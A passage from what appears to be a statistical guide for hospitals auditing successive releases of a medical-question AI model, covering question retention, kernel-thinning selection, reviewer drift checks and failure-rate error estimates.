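| 50 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Keeping questions barely improves the estimate of the current failure rate. Survey statisticians can use the old verdicts to correct for a kept half that happened to be unusually hard or easy, but in the first case, with 50 questions kept, this would reduce the standard error of the current rate by only about 4%. Kept questions also become less representative as patients' needs change, and they may leak into training data. A hospital should replace all 100 questions if it only wants the current rate. If it also wants to track change, keeping about 30 is a reasonable compromise, and using each question for no more than two releases limits the damage from a leak.

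### One release cycle

Suppose the developer announces a new version and the hospital can afford 100 reviews of that version's answers. The hospital can run the audit in seven steps.

1. The hospital collects 10,000 recent questions and has the new version answer each one once. If privacy rules prevent it from storing that many questions, it should sample 100 at random as they arrive, which needs no pool.

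2. It runs the two-sample test on the old and new questions and compares the judge's scores for the two versions' answers. If either comparison reveals something unfamiliar, such as photographs of pills, nobody knows whether the old features predict failures on it. Random sampling is then safer for this release.

3. It keeps 30 questions, chosen at random from those that joined the audit set last time, and removes any that the developer has seen. If it doesn't need to measure change, or if earlier versions failed on unrelated questions, it should instead draw all 100 afresh.

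4. It chooses 70 new questions by kernel thinning, using several independent small sets if it wants an error bar. It then compares their MMD to the new pool with the typical value for random sets of the same size. Unless the thinned sets match the pool much better and the kernel had an *R*² clearly above zero on earlier verdicts, it should draw the 70 at random.

5. The pharmacists review the new version's 100 answers in one shuffled list. The hospital can add 20 old answers that passed last time, to check whether the pharmacists have become stricter. This costs another $1,720. If a stricter standard would fail 5% of the old passes, the 20 answers have a 64% chance of including at least one of those. If many old verdicts change in both directions, the verdicts are too noisy for matching to help much, and random sampling is the better choice next time. Any search for rare failures needs its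 own share of the budget.

6. The hospital estimates the current failure rate from the 70 new questions and the change from all 100. At a true rate of 6%, a random 70 gives a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 for a random 100. If the mix of questions hasn't changed, it can use all 100 for the current rate too. A hospital that must give a regulator an upper limit on serious errors should have drawn the answers at random, because the simple formula for that limit requires it.

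7. It adds the new verdicts to its records and recalculates how well the kernel's features predict them. If *R*² has fallen close to zero, it should use random sampling for the next release and treat those verdicts as a pilot for a better kernel.
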